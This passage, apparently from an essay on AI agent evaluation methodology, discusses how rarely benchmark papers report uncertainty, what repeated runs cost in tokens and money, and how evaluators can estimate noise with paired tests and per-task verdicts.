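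The interval is based on the average difference between A and B on each of the 496 tasks. The mean of these differences has a standard error of 0.9 points. The four missing tasks could change the gap by at most about 0.8 points. A one-sentence headline could be "A and B score about the same."

### What papers and leaderboards report now

Most published results contain much less than this. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced or studied language-model benchmarks and found that statistical tests were rare. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), 16% of those articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The articles date from 2018 to 2024 and cover language-model benchmarks in general, so current agent papers may do better or worse.

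Mustahsan and colleagues note that many agent benchmarks report a single run without an uncertainty interval, and Hajimiri and colleagues describe the same practice in work on web agents. In three runs by Hajimiri and colleagues, with the same step limit for both agents, a plain agent beat an agent with added memory or skills in one run and lost to it in another, so a paper based on one run could have reported either result.

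*Rollout Cards* (2026) examined 50 popular code repositories for training and testing agents, and none reported the number of failed or skipped runs beside the main scores. The paper proposes that researchers publish the full record of each attempt, together with the scoring rules and a list of everything they dropped.

Some leaderboards do publish useful data. SWE-bench releases the verdict on every task for most submissions, which made the audit possible. But only 61 of the 134 entries on Verified named a single model in a usable form, so readers often can't tell exactly what was scored.

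### The case against more runs

Repeating an agent evaluation can be expensive. The 60,000 attempts in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* used 25.58 billion tokens, or about 213 million for each run of 500 tasks. At that rate, comparing two agents with the nine runs each needed to detect a typical 2-point difference would take about 3.8 billion tokens, and detecting a 1-point difference would take about 15 billion. Requiring this many runs in every paper would exclude many university groups. Even in 2024, Le Sellier De Chezelles and colleagues spent about $1,030 to run one model once through eight web benchmarks, and they skipped the weakest models on the hardest benchmark to save money.

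Extra runs of the same tasks also have limited value for estimating performance on new tasks. In an example by Miller, where task difficulty is spread evenly, a second run of every task reduces the variance of the score by a third, but even unlimited runs can't reduce it by more than two thirds. The evaluator may gain more by spending the money on new tasks or on repairing bad tests.

Some researchers use agents to search for discoveries rather than to rank the agents, so the best attempt matters most. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which gives agents open scientific problems, presents its results this way. It repeated only six of its benchmarks, with three extra runs each. On one, the agent found the key idea in two of four runs. A discovery is useful even if the agent makes it only once, but anyone deciding whether to pay for another attempt needs the success rate, and two successes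 in four runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 93%.

The cost of evaluation is a good reason to run less, but it doesn't make a small difference between agents more reliable. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) found across eight benchmarks that a well-chosen subset of tasks predicted the full ranking well, with rank correlations of 0.90 to 0.96, but predicted scores much less well when the agent software changed. Even when the correlation is high over a wide range of agents, closely ranked agents can swap places, so a subset is suitable for finding the leading group but not for ordering it.

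*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) instead used a single task and ran each combination of model and agent software on it 52 times. This measures variation precisely for that task but gives little information about variation on other tasks.

An evaluator who can afford only one run of an expensive agent can still publish the verdict for each task, apply a paired test, grade the finished work twice, and use a cheaper agent to estimate the noise floor. If the gap between the agents is smaller than that floor, the result should be reported as a tie. More runs are worth paying for only if someone's decision depends on knowing which agent is better.
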